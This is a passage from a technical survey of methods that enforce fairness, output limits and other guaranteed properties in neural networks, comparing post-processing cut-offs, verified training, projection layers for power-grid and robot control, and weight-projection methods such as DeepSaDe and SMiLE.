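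However, the bank now rejects someone in group A with a score of 0.6 and approves someone in group B with a score of 0.5. If the scores do not depend on group membership, this also breaks individual fairness, because the rejected applicant would have got the loan as a member of group B.

Separate cut-offs for each group are hard to beat. Suppose two people in group A have scores of 0.6 and 0.7, and a rule approves only the person with 0.6. Approving the other person instead leaves the approval rate unchanged and makes a correct decision more likely. The best rule therefore approves people in each group from the highest score down, and the only remaining choice is where to stop. Changing the data or the training can at best lead to the same decisions, unless it also produces more accurate scores.

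Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove more generally that, for a wide range of fairness measures, the best trade-offs between fairness and the decision-maker's goal all consist of group-specific cut-offs on the probability of success. This holds whether engineers change the data, the training or the decisions. In one of their examples, a training method produced group-specific cut-offs without access to the protected attribute.

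With some measures, such as the share of approved people who repay, the best rule can favour weaker candidates. Under the separate cut-offs above, the expected share is 80% in group A and 65% in group B. Approving A's 0.7 and 0.6 but rejecting its 0.9 would make both shares 65%. Here it would be better to approve only the 0.8 from group B, which would make both shares 80%, but Wilms and Heitz show that the best trade-off sometimes includes rejecting the strongest candidates.

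Equalised odds is harder to achieve than demographic parity because the engineer needs to know who repaid, and exact equality may require making some decisions at random. The same applicant could then get different answers on different days. Allowing a small gap between the groups can remove the need for randomness.

### Comparing the stages on real data

Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that earlier studies often compared cut-offs with other methods unfairly. The methods used different underlying models, so a fairness method could look better just because its model was better. Engineers also usually set cut-offs to achieve exact equality, while many other methods achieve approximate equality, which reduces accuracy less.

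Their solution to the first problem, "unprocessing", takes a model trained for fairness and resets its cut-offs to maximise accuracy alone. This shows how good the model's scores are and allows a comparison with ordinary models. For the second, they developed a way to find the best cut-offs for any permitted gap.

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six tabular datasets, in 11 scenarios. The main experiments used five datasets from a US census survey, with four racial groups and equalised odds as the goal. For each of these datasets, they trained 1,000 models, using 50 settings for each of 20 combinations of model type and fairness method. They then chose the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and varied its cut-offs. At every level of fairness, it matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error.

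On three of the five census datasets, though, the chosen model itself came from a fairness method. Such methods can produce more accurate scores, perhaps because some use much more computation. Exponentiated gradient, for example, took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. It therefore makes sense to choose the model with the most accurate scores, whatever method produced it, and then adjust the cut-offs.

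The theory behind the result requires scores close to the best possible. Cruz and Hardt suggest that good models come close to this on tabular data. Their experiments included neural networks, but the most accurate models were all based on decision trees. They did not test images or text, where scores may be further from the best possible.

Post-processing also did well in *Where to Intervene?*, by Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), which tests fairness methods on artificial records that protect people's privacy. A program generates the records from real data and adds noise to limit any one person's influence. A number ε controls the protection, and at ε = 0.05, changing one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most about 5%. The noise can make models less fair as well as less accurate.

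Angelozzi and Arcolezi compared eight fairness methods on four datasets at 12 privacy levels, repeating each experiment 20 times. Reweighing reliably reduced the fairness gaps but lowered accuracy somewhat. Training methods preserved accuracy better but reduced the gaps less. Learned Fair Representations nearly closed the gaps but greatly lowered accuracy, and on COMPAS it sometimes left only one of the two labels, so training failed.

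Two post-processing methods tended to give the best trade-offs. One adjusts decisions to achieve equalised odds, and the other changes borderline decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. The post-processing methods' lead may be partly because they used real records for their adjustments in the main experiments, while the other methods had only artificial ones. None of the three model types was a neural network.

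ABCFair does use neural networks. It covers ten methods and seven definitions of group fairness, but its only post-processing method is Cruz and Hardt's, so it does not compare the stages evenly. Its most unusual dataset covers 856 school students. The training labels are people's possibly biased predictions of how the students would do, while the test labels are the students' actual results. Defrance and colleagues can therefore test whether a fairer model is less accurate or only disagrees with biased labels, as in Francobaldi's hiring example.

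### When cut-offs make things worse

Separate cut-offs can also increase unfairness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied a standard cut-off tool to models in eight settings, including criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. The tool reduced the gap in approval rates in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and setting where the gap was initially above 20 percentage points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where it was initially below 5 points.

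Chance is a likely reason for the harm in nearly fair models. With 100 people in each group and an approval rate of 50%, chance alone typically moves the measured gap by about 7 points. An engineer who adjusts the cut-offs to remove a 3-point gap may therefore be correcting noise. Narla's follow-up checks support this explanation for the five failures with large gaps. Each became an improvement after Narla excluded very small groups or chose the cut-offs on data held back from training.

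The counts are small, and two of the eight settings used the same law-school data. Still, the results suggest measuring the gap before trying to correct it. Narla also recommends monitoring the gap after deployment, since it can reopen when the applicants change or the company retrains the model.

### What each stage needs

Separate cut-offs require the protected attribute for every decision. Defrance and colleagues point out that this raises privacy concerns and is often infeasible. For example, a bank may not know an applicant's race. Reweighing and penalties can use the attribute only during training.

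However, those methods require control over the data or the training, which a company that buys a finished model lacks. For that company, adjusting the cut-offs may be the only option. A company that publishes a dataset can balance the data but cannot guarantee that the models others train on it will be fair.

### Individual fairness: removing the attribute

The simplest way to enforce individual fairness is to leave the protected attribute out of the network's inputs. The architecture then guarantees that any two people who differ only in that attribute get the same output, whatever the network's weights.

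In *CertiFair*, Khedr and Shoukry (2022) object that other features can reveal the attribute, as a postcode may indicate race. We therefore shouldn't expect group fairness from such a network, but the guarantee of individual fairness as defined here still holds. Engineers need other methods if the attribute is already an input to a finished network, or if they want to use it in training.

### FETA: a majority vote at run time

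*FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022) corrects the answers of a trained ReLU network while it is in use. For each applicant, FETA returns the network's majority answer across all combinations of protected attributes, with the other features held fixed. With three age bands and two genders, each applicant has six versions, and if the network approves four of them, FETA approves all six. A solver searches for the versions with the opposite answer, so the program does not have to run the network on each one.

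Mohammadi and colleagues prove that the model corrected by FETA is individually fair for every input. Francobaldi's table correctly labels FETA "guaranteed" but lists its property as local, although the proof is global.

FETA's proof assumes that ties always go to the same answer. The published pseudocode instead reverses the network's answer when exactly half of the versions disagree with it. If gender is the only protected attribute and the network approves a man but rejects an otherwise identical woman, the pseudocode rejects the man and approves the woman. Anyone implementing FETA should use the mathematical definition.

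The correction can lower accuracy, so Mohammadi and colleagues also retrain the network on counterexamples before applying it. The table gives the accuracy of each version.

| Dataset | Original network | Corrected | Retrained and corrected | Attributes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 76.7% | 74.2% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| IPUMS Adult | 81.6% | 73.2% | 79.5% | 78.9% |
| Law School | 82.7% | 74.4% | 84.1% | 74.2% |

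On IPUMS Adult, retraining reduced the share of test cases with a counterexample from 89% to 15%. Retraining alone provides no guarantee, but it speeds up the later correction, cutting inference time on this dataset from about 120 seconds to 10.

The last column unfairly makes removing the protected attributes look like a poor choice. FETA's final answer also depends only on the unprotected features, so a large enough network without the protected attributes could compute the same function. But Mohammadi and colleagues trained the networks in the last column on only 1% of the data for IPUMS Adult and 2% for Law School, the same fractions they used for retraining, while FETA started from networks they had already trained.

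### CertiFair: a fairness bound in the loss

Khedr and Shoukry add a fairness penalty during training and run a verifier afterwards. Both steps use two copies of the network, one for each person in a pair. The penalty is an upper bound on how far apart the two outputs can be. The verifier searches for two similar people who get different answers.

Khedr and Shoukry prove that the network is fair if this bound is zero at the end of training. However, their formula for the bound covers all pairs of people in the input region, including pairs with nothing in common. The bound can reach zero only if everyone in the region gets the same output, so this result cannot guarantee that a useful model is fair.

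The penalty also tends to over-enforce fairness, because it pushes the outputs for very different people closer together. On the German credit data, Khedr and Shoukry raised the penalty coefficient until the whole network passed verification, but its accuracy fell to 66.3%, lower than the roughly 70% achieved by calling every applicant a good risk.

The verifier provides the useful proofs. Khedr and Shoukry divide the input space into one part for each combination of categorical features, and count the parts in which the verifier finds no counterexample. The table shows the results when similar people differ only in the protected attribute.

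| Dataset | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Verified parts without penalty | Verified parts with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.6% | 82.3% | 1.8% | 97.9% |
| German credit | 75.3% | 72.7% | 14.8% | 92.6% |
| COMPAS | 68.3% | 65.1% | 47.2% | 100% |
| Law School | 87.6% | 84.9% | 34.2% | 70.1% |

This helps settle whether CertiFair is certified or guaranteed, which Francobaldi's thesis describes inconsistently. The COMPAS model has a guarantee over the whole input space. The Adult model does not, but it could serve as a certified model if the program running it warned about anyone outside the verified parts of that space. The thesis also describes the verifier as complete in the text but incomplete in another table. Khedr and Shoukry describe it as sound and complete.

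They also tested a stricter rule, which counts people as similar even if their numerical features, such as age or working hours, differ slightly. The verified share reached 100% on Adult and COMPAS. But as in the robustness case, small steps connect any two ages, so a classifier that never changes its answer over a small step must ignore age altogether. If the verifier checked the full range of every numerical feature, these models base their decisions only on categorical features.

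### PROF: repairing the last layer

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights of a trained network. Its method, PROF, starts with a list of people whom the network treats unfairly. For each person, it considers versions of their input with every combination of protected attributes and, optionally, small changes to other features. Gradient descent first adjusts the earlier layers to make their outputs for these versions more alike. A solver then finds the smallest change to the last layer that gives all versions of a person the same answer.

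The solver relies on bounds for the values entering the last layer, and loose bounds lead to larger changes than necessary. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, where

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)

The protected attribute x₁ runs from 0 to 8, and x₂ from −1 to 1. The network approves an applicant if its output is at least zero. It approves (4, 0), with an output of 0.2, but rejects (8, 1), with an output of −0.6.

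Interval bounds allow h₁ and h₂ to reach 14 at the same time, which is impossible, so the solver must shrink both weights from 0.1 to 0.036 to be safe. PROF's linear bounds allow weights of 0.051. The true maximum of h₁ + h₂ is 16, so shrinking the weights to 0.0625 would be enough.

Ma and colleagues prove that if the solver finds a solution, the repaired network is fair on the whole set of similar inputs for every person on the list. PROF therefore guarantees local fairness for those people but not for anyone else. They report that unfairness fell by 95.93% on the full datasets and by 93.16% over the entire input space, compared with 71.44% and 72.67% for the best rival method. These reductions are measurements rather than guarantees, so counterexamples can remain.

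If every possible applicant must be treated fairly, PROF's guarantee is too narrow. The easiest solution for a new network is to leave out the protected attribute. FETA's majority vote suits a small network already in use. Francobaldi's SMiLE also aims for a global guarantee.

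## Limits on outputs in control and power systems: penalties and projection layers

Grid operators repeatedly decide how much electricity each power station should produce. A solver can compute the cheapest safe plan each time, but this can take too long, so researchers train networks to produce a plan directly from the current demand. The plan is useless if it overloads a line or fails to meet demand. Unlike monotonicity and fairness, these limits concern one input at a time, so a program can check each output and correct it before anyone uses it.

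### The task

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-SKM-Net*, use a standard model grid with 118 buses, the points where lines, power stations and consumers connect. The input is the demand at each bus. The outputs are each station's production P and a voltage angle θ at each bus, which together determine the flow along every line. The aim is to minimise the total cost, the sum of ½cP² + bP over all stations, under three rules:

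- At every bus, production minus demand equals the power that flows out along the lines.
- Every station stays between its minimum and maximum production.
- The flow along every line stays within the line's capacity.

This model simplifies the physics of alternating current so that all three rules are linear. For an input x and output y, they take the form A(x)y ≤ b(x) and C(x)y = d(x). The allowed outputs depend on the input, so the condition R must be able to include x.

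Robot control has a similar form. The input is the robot's position and speed, and the output is an action such as an acceleration. Avoiding an obstacle depends on future states, but engineers can turn it into a limit on the present action. They choose a function h, called a control barrier function, that is zero or positive only in safe states, and require that h never fall faster than αh. This maximum rate shrinks to zero as h does, so h never becomes negative. For many systems, the limit is linear in the action.

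### Why a penalty leaves violations

These networks often train without example answers, using the objective value of the proposed plan as the loss. Training lowers this value, but the plans with the lowest values usually violate the constraints. In *HardNet*, Min and Azizan (2024) trained networks on a benchmark with 100 outputs, 50 equations and 50 limits, where the lowest objective value that satisfies every constraint is −14.28. A network without constraints reached −27.43 by violating all 50 equations. Adding a squared penalty brought every output within its limits but left all 50 equations unsatisfied.

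As in the one-weight model, a squared penalty shrinks violations without removing them. This problem is worst for equations, because any error violates them, while an output can satisfy a limit with some margin.

A penalty can also fail completely if its weight is too small. Suppose the task is to minimise −y with y ≤ 1, and the penalty is λ · max(0, y − 1). If λ is below 1, the total loss keeps falling as y grows, so training never converges. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) gives this risk as one reason to avoid penalties.

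Another weakness is that a penalty acts only on the training inputs. Min and Azizan fitted a curve that had to stay within known bounds, using training inputs between −1.2 and 1.2 and test inputs between −2 and 2. The worst violation averaged 3.70 with a penalty and 3.16 without one. Their projection method, HardNet, had no violations, and its squared error was 0.16 instead of 2.36 because the bounds constrained the curve outside the training range. When the training data covered the whole range, HardNet's error was slightly higher than the others'.

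### HardNet: a formula for linear limits

For a single linear limit a·y ≤ b, the nearest allowed output is

P(y) = y − a · max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖²

Suppose two power stations share a line that can carry 1 unit, so y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, and the network outputs (0.8, 0.7). Here a = (1, 1), the excess is 0.5 and ‖a‖² = 2, so the projection lowers each value by 0.25, to (0.55, 0.45). It leaves an output within the limit unchanged.

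HardNet extends this to several linear quantities, each with a lower bound in l and an upper bound in u:

P(y) = y + A⁺[max(0, l − Ay) − max(0, Ay − u)], where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

A, l and u can depend on the input. The formula moves every quantity that breaks a bound exactly onto that bound and leaves the other quantities unchanged, so the result is not always the nearest allowed output. For example, if we add the limit y₁ ≤ 0.9, which the proposal already satisfies, HardNet keeps y₁ at 0.8 and takes the whole reduction from y₂, giving (0.8, 0.2).

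The inverse in the formula exists only if A has full row rank, meaning that no row is a combination of the others, so A cannot have more rows than there are outputs. Ordinary problems easily break this condition. For example, adding y₂ ≤ 0.9 gives three rows for two outputs. A more general version of A⁺ exists even then, but it gives about (0.63, 0.53), and the sum of 1.17 still exceeds the limit.

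Zhao and colleagues saw this failure in a problem with five outputs, five limits and three equations, where HardNet violated 99.98% of the equations. Their method, CAffNet, projects onto many combinations of constraints and keeps the nearest result that satisfies every constraint. It had no violations, but it took about 1.3 seconds on the 1,000 test problems, compared with under 2 milliseconds for HardNet. The number of combinations can roughly double with each new constraint, so the method looks impractical for a grid with hundreds of line limits.

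### Πnet: repeated projection onto simple sets

Πnet searches for the nearest allowed output under any number of convex constraints. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Πnet represents the allowed set as the overlap of two simpler sets. In the example with three limits, we can add a variable s for the sum of the outputs. The two sets are then the plane where s = y₁ + y₂ and the box where y₁ ≤ 0.9, y₂ ≤ 0.9 and s ≤ 1.

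Projecting onto the plane takes a matrix multiplication, and projecting onto the box only requires clipping each number. The established Douglas–Rachford algorithm alternates between the two projections while pulling the result towards the network's proposal. It converges to (0.55, 0.45), the nearest point that satisfies all three limits. In practice Πnet stops after a fixed number of rounds, such as 50, so the equations hold but an output may still exceed a limit slightly.

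Training also requires the gradient of the projected output with respect to the network's proposal y. Differentiating through every round of the algorithm would use a lot of memory. Once the algorithm has converged, however, another round Φ leaves the result s unchanged, so s = Φ(s, y). Differentiating this equation gives a linear system for the gradient, without going back through the rounds.

### DC3: completing the equations, then correcting

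DC3 (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) uses a network to predict only some of the outputs and solves the equations for the rest. It then takes gradient steps to reduce any violations of the limits while keeping the equations satisfied.

Suppose two stations must produce exactly 1 unit together, and the first can produce at most 0.6. If the network predicts y₁ = 0.8, the equation gives y₂ = 0.2. Each gradient step of size 0.1 on the squared excess removes a fifth of the excess, so ten steps, DC3's default, reduce it from 0.2 to about 0.02. A step size of 0.5 would remove the excess in one step, while any step size above 1 would make it grow.

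DC3 diverged with its default settings on problems with 1,000 outputs, and Grontas and colleagues had to reduce the step size to 10⁻⁸ to train it. DC3 accepts nonlinear constraints, but its convergence guarantee covers only linear ones.

### Nonlinear constraints to a tolerance

HardNet++ replaces each nonlinear constraint with a straight-line approximation at the current output, takes a step similar to HardNet's, and repeats:

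y_new = y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r

Here r lists the violations, J contains the slopes of the constraints, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a small positive number that damps the step. Without damping, each step must run parallel to the boundaries of the satisfied constraints, and the method can get stuck on curved boundaries. Damping also removes the rank condition, because it ensures that the inverse always exists.

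Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) prove in *HardNet++* that, under certain assumptions, each correction step shrinks the violation by at least a constant factor. One assumption implies that the total violation has a nonzero slope wherever it is positive. That condition can fail even in simple cases. A planned position at the exact centre of a round obstacle violates the constraint, but the constraint's slope is zero there, so the correction is also zero.

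One test of HardNet++ used a robot that plans ten moves around an obstacle, with 50 outputs and 80 constraints. On average, the objective value was 1.4% above the optimum for HardNet++, 13.6% for DC3 and 24.8% for a penalty method. However, after 500 correction steps, HardNet++'s largest error in the equations of motion was still 0.058, while DC3 satisfied those equations exactly. HardNet++ did better on the obstacle rule, with a worst violation of 0.006 against DC3's 0.066.

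ENFORCE, by Lastrucci and Schweidtmann, also projects repeatedly onto straight-line approximations, but Goertzen and colleagues note that it handles only equations.

A program can check these rules using only one input and its output, so it can test every output before using it and call a solver when one fails. This guarantees that every output used satisfies the rules, even if the network was trained with a penalty.

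### Violations, cost and run time

The benchmark with 100 outputs comes from the DC3 paper, and several later papers reuse it. Min and Azizan report the results below. The violation columns give the largest violation in each test problem, averaged over the problems.

| Method | Cost above optimum | Equation violation | Limit violation | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver (IPOPT) | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1,182 ms |
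| Network alone | below optimum | 15.1 | 12.1 | 0.3 ms |
| Penalty | 8.1% | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 ms |
| DC3 | 12.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 ms |
| HardNet | 1.3% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 ms |

This problem has as many constraints as outputs, the most that HardNet's rank condition allows. On problems generated the same way, Πnet came within 0.07% of the optimum on average. With 1,000 outputs, the solver took nearly three hours for a batch of 1,024 problems, and Πnet took 0.28 seconds.

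Zhu and colleagues tested their own method, T-SKM-Net, on a power-grid problem. It first moves the output to the nearest point that satisfies the equations. It then repeatedly projects onto the most violated limit in a random sample, while keeping the equations satisfied. On average, this moves the output at most √5 (about 2.2) times as far as necessary. T-SKM-Net took 4 to 6 milliseconds per plan, compared with 52 for DC3 and 141 for the solver pandapower. Zhu and colleagues count DC3's largest limit violation, 0.0004, as a failure, but it is within the 0.001 tolerance they state for their own method, so T-SKM-Net's clearer advantage over DC3 is speed.

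The comparison with pandapower may also overstate the benefit of using a network, because the grid problem is convex and fast solvers exist for convex problems. On similar convex problems with 100 outputs, Zhu and colleagues found that the solver OSQP took about 1 millisecond or less, roughly as long as T-SKM-Net, and gave better answers. On one small convex problem, Grontas and colleagues measured 0.6 milliseconds for OSQP and 5.5 milliseconds for Πnet. The case for a network is stronger when the problem is large or non-convex, or when someone needs thousands of answers at once.

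### Projecting during training or only afterwards

In the one-weight model, adding the output ceiling only after training could increase the error. On a larger problem, Grontas and colleagues trained one network with Πnet's projection and another with a penalty, adding the projection to the second only for testing. After about 8 seconds of training, the first network's objective value was 0.2% above the optimum, and the second's was 2.2% above. Longer training reduced the first gap to 0.07% but did not improve the second network. Constraint violations were the same because both networks used the same projection at test time.

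Projecting a network's output only after training can satisfy a rule but miss the best allowed answer. Suppose the cost is lowest at y = x + 2, but the rule is y ≤ x and the best allowed answer is y = x − 2. A network trained without the rule learns y = x + 2, and projection then moves this only to y = x.

Robot experiments also favour projecting during training. When Zhao and colleagues added CAffNet's projection only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. In Min and Azizan's test, correcting a fixed controller at each moment gave a control cost of 948, while training a network with HardNet on top of the same controller reduced it to 519. This comparison is less direct because the fixed controller was not a trained network.

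Zhu and colleagues found almost no difference between training with the projection and applying it only afterwards. On the grid, training with the projection reduced the largest cost gap from 0.0025% to 0.0020%, and an extra loss on the network's raw output reduced it further to 0.0008%. The uncorrected network was already within 0.035% of the optimal cost, so there was little left to gain. On the convex problems with 50 or more limits, both versions finished 17% to 20% short of the optimum, so the shortfall seems to come from something other than when the projection is applied. They also often switch the projection on only for the last 10% to 20% of training, which makes the two versions more alike.

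Where limits are enforced probably matters most when the outputs that minimize the objective lie far outside the limits and projection has to move them a long way.

### Lost gradients at the boundary

Projection during training can block learning, as the output ceiling did in the one-weight model. In the example with y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, the proposals (0.8, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.8) both become (0.55, 0.45), because changing both proposed values by the same amount has no effect while their sum exceeds 1. If the correct answer is (0.3, 0.2), both projected outputs need to fall by 0.25, but the gradient in that direction is zero. Training on this example alone therefore stalls, even though the correct answer satisfies the constraint.

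Min and Azizan reproduced this stall with a single training example and a small step size. Adding a second example or using a larger step size avoided it, so they expect it to be rare when training uses batches. They also suggest training with a penalty first and switching the projection on later.

*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* changes the projection. If a proposal is outside the allowed set, the method moves it to the boundary along a straight line towards a fixed point inside the set, called the anchor. The method then multiplies the distance from the anchor by a factor r, which is below 1 but approaches 1 for distant proposals. With the anchor at (0, 0) and one possible choice of r, (0.8, 0.7) becomes (0.41, 0.36) and (0.9, 0.8) becomes (0.42, 0.37). The two proposals now give different outputs, so the gradient does not vanish.

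This method never produces an output on the boundary, where the best plan often lies, for example when a cheap power station should run at full capacity. It also shrinks outputs that were already allowed, so it doesn't suit a trained network.

In a test on investment portfolios, soft-radial projection achieved a return-to-risk ratio of 0.70, compared with 0.44 for nearest-point projection. In a test that assigned taxis to city zones, soft-radial projection served 84% of demand and nearest-point projection served 72%. But clipping outputs along the line from the anchor also served 84%, even though it loses gradients as nearest-point projection does. Lost gradients may therefore not explain the whole difference.

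### What the approximation theorems promise

Min and Azizan prove that HardNet is a universal approximator for functions that obey its limits. This means that if ordinary networks can approximate such a function arbitrarily closely, networks with HardNet's projection can too. The proof assumes a bounded input region, limits whose matrix A varies continuously with the input, and the rank condition. *Soft-Radial Projection* and *CAffNet* contain similar theorems for their own methods.

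The main step in HardNet's proof is to show that projection multiplies the network's error by at most a fixed factor. For nearest-point projection onto a convex set, this factor is 1, because moving an output to the nearest allowed point never takes it further from an allowed target.

HardNet's factor can be much larger. Suppose the limits apply to y₁ + y₂ and y₁ + 1.01y₂, and only the second quantity is too high, by 0.01. HardNet must lower it without changing the first, so it raises y₁ by 1 and lowers y₂ by 1, changing each output by 100 times the violation. The theorem still holds, but the underlying network has to be extremely accurate.

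The theorem shows that the projection itself doesn't exclude useful functions. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) relies on this result when it uses HardNet to restrict a learned model of a physical system to stable behaviour. The theorem doesn't establish how large the network must be or whether training will find a good solution.

### Rules that do not suit a projection layer

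Nearest-point projection works poorly when the allowed set is not convex. If an obstacle lies straight ahead, the nearest safe position may be on its left or its right, and a tiny change in the network's output can switch the projection from one side to the other. Πnet excludes nonconvex sets. Control barrier functions often avoid the problem by replacing the obstacle with a linear limit on the action, but that limit can be stricter than necessary. In Min and Azizan's test, the paths from DC3 and the penalty appeared to miss the obstacles while breaking the stricter limit.

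Every projection also needs at least one allowed output. The benchmark's limits were chosen so that one always exists, but on a real grid, demand can exceed what the power stations and lines can deliver, leaving no allowed output.

Finally, the layer must work out the allowed set from the current input alone, just as a program that blocks forbidden tokens in a language model must. This rules out relational properties such as monotonicity. Enforcing them requires searching over other inputs, as in COMET, or changing the whole network, as in weight projection.

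## One method for many properties: projecting the weights in DeepSaDe and SMiLE

A projection layer corrects one output at a time, and most methods that guarantee a relational property work only for that property. Sign constraints, for example, make a network monotone but not fair. DeepSaDe and SMiLE can each enforce many properties with one procedure, which adjusts the network's weights during training until the chosen property holds. Complexity theory helps explain why this is difficult.

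### Why enforcing is harder than finding a counterexample

Marro and Lombardi compare an attacker's task with an engineer's in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. The attacker has a fixed ReLU classifier and one input, and looks for another input within distance ε of the first that the classifier labels differently. The engineer also has one input, but looks for weights that make such an attack impossible.

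The attacker's problem is NP-complete, so a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. The engineer's problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which is probably harder. Under a standard conjecture, even a machine that solved every NP problem instantly could not solve all Σ₂ᴾ problems efficiently.

The difference arises because the attacker has to find only one nearby input with a different label, while the engineer has to find weights that keep the label the same for all nearby inputs. A single input is enough to prove that an attack works, but proving that a set of weights works requires ruling out every counterexample.

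The proof uses the fact that ReLU networks can compute logical formulas. If a and b are each 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) equals 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − a swaps 0 and 1. Together, these two operations can build any logical formula. Suppose a formula has 50 yes-or-no weights and 50 yes-or-no inputs. An attack needs only one setting of the inputs, but showing that a setting of the weights is safe can mean ruling out all 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) input settings.

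The theorem allows restrictions on the weights. Without them, the engineer could set every weight to zero, which would make the classifier constant and therefore robust.

These are worst-case results, so robust training may be easier for particular networks and data. The proofs construct networks without establishing how likely they are to arise in practice. Marro and Lombardi still expect the gap to matter, because "exists for all" logic puzzles are much harder for real solvers than "exists" puzzles.

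Checks at run time avoid this asymmetry. Counter-Attack, a method by Marro and Lombardi, attacks every input the model receives and flags the input if the attack succeeds within ε. If someone changes an image x by at most ε and the result, x′, gets a different label, then x is a counterexample for x′, so an exact attack on x′ succeeds and Counter-Attack flags it. To get past the check with a larger change, an attacker must find an x′ with the wrong label where every input within ε of x′ has that same label. The attacker therefore has to solve the "exists for all" problem, while the defender only has to solve an NP problem for each input.

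Counter-Attack is a certified enforcer in this report's terms, but its exact attacks are slow. Marro and Lombardi's experiments used about 45,000 hours of processor-core time, even though their networks had at most about 80,000 parameters. Faster heuristic attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest counterexample by only 2% to 5% on average, but they cannot certify an input.

To get a guarantee from training, an engineer has to simplify the "for all" part of the problem. DeepSaDe and SMiLE do this by focusing on the last layer, which is linear.

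### DeepSaDe: a solver for the last layer

*DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) trains the earlier layers with gradient descent and the last layer with a constraint solver. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the last layer turns the embedding into the output. DeepSaDe computes a range for each number in the embedding, using the same interval arithmetic as IBP. These ranges form a box. If the last layer obeys the rule for every embedding in the box, the whole network obeys it.

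Many rules also depend on the input. One test rule required a bank to refuse a loan to anyone who earns less than $5,000 and has no credit history. DeepSaDe copies the relevant features directly to the last layer so that the solver can use them.

A simpler rule is to refuse everyone without a credit history. Let c be 1 for people with a credit history and 0 for the rest, let the embedding be a single number z between −2 and 2, and let the bank approve anyone with a positive score. A last layer that computes the score as z + 3c − 2.5 satisfies the rule, because the score is at most −0.5 when c = 0. People with a credit history score z + 0.5, so the network can still approve or refuse them on other grounds.

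At each training step, DeepSaDe tries several new settings of the last layer along the direction that lowers the loss, starting with the furthest, and takes the first one that obeys the rule. If none does, a solver searches a small region around the current weights for a setting that obeys the rule and satisfies as many soft constraints as possible, such as "this prediction is within 5 of its label". If the region contains no solution, DeepSaDe randomly flips signs in the gradient and tries another direction.

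The earlier layers then take an ordinary gradient step. This changes the box, so the rule may no longer hold. DeepSaDe therefore tests and saves its candidate models just before this step.

Goyal and colleagues compared DeepSaDe with networks trained with a penalty or, for the digits, with no enforcement.

| Task | Rule | Measure | DeepSaDe | Comparison | Training time, DeepSaDe | Training time, comparison |
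|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household expenses | Total below income; going out below 5% of income | Squared error | 38.4 | 30.5 | 28 hours | 4 minutes |
| Loans | Refuse if low salary and no credit history | Accuracy | 80.0% | 80.2% | 7 minutes | 45 seconds |
| Music genres | Beatles songs are rock or pop | Accuracy | 80.1% | 82.5% | 1.8 hours | 2 minutes |
| Four handwritten digits | Digits sum to more than 10 | All four correct | 6.6% | 23.9% | 63 hours | 54 minutes |
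| Sushi preferences | Answer is a consistent ranking | Whole ranking correct | 11.1% | 4.1% | 4.9 hours | 5 minutes |

Goyal and colleagues report that DeepSaDe took 10 to 500 times as long to train as the other methods. Accuracy barely changed on the loans, fell sharply on the digits and rose on the sushi rankings, where the penalty had to be so large that it outweighed the data.

The expenses task shows the benefit of the extra time. The network trained with a penalty obeyed the rules on 93.5% of the test households, but for 97% of all the households in the data, a verifier found a nearby counterexample. DeepSaDe had no counterexamples.

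The guarantee covers only a limited range of inputs, and Goyal and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest values in the training data as the limits. The guarantee would then not cover a household with a higher income than any in the data.

### SMiLE: bounds that hold for any backbone

DeepSaDe calculates its box from the weights of the earlier layers. Francobaldi and Lombardi (2024), in *SMLE*, build the box into the network instead. (Later papers call the method SMiLE.) The network has four parts:

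- The backbone h can be any network that turns an input x into an embedding z.
- Two much simpler models, l and u, give a lower and an upper bound for each number in the embedding. They can be constants or small networks, and training adjusts them.
- A clip moves any number outside its bounds to the nearest bound.
- A linear layer g, called the head, turns the clipped embedding into the output.

The whole network computes

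f(x) = g(max(l(x), min(u(x), h(x))))

The input to the head always lies between the bounds, whatever the backbone does, so a verifier needs to check only the head and the bounds. For the same reason, once the property holds, no change to the backbone's weights can break it, whereas in DeepSaDe a gradient step on the earlier layers can.

SMiLE enforces a property with a counterexample generator and a projector. The generator is a solver that searches for a pair, an input x that satisfies Q and an embedding within the bounds for x, for which the head's output violates R. If no such pair exists, the property holds. If the solver finds one, it may be a false alarm, because the backbone might not produce that embedding for x. The generator is therefore a sound but incomplete verifier.

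Weak counterexamples would lead to tiny corrections, so the generator searches for the pair whose output needs the largest shift to become acceptable. For linear limits, it maximises the total amount by which the output exceeds them.

The projector then makes the smallest change to the head's weights that fixes the stored counterexamples. Storing only the latest counterexample was enough for linear limits.

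Training has three phases. Pretraining fits the data without enforcing the property. In the main phase, the program runs the generator and the projector once after each gradient step. In post-training, it stops using the data and runs only the generator and the projector, repeatedly, until the generator proves that no counterexample is left or the program reaches a round limit.

### Over-enforcement

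Ignoring the backbone makes checking easier but can restrict the network more than necessary. Suppose the embedding is a single number z with bounds of 0.2 and 0.8 for every input, the head is 1.5z, and the output must not exceed 1. The generator finds z = 0.8, where the output is 1.2. If the projector can change only the slope, it reduces the head to 1.25z.

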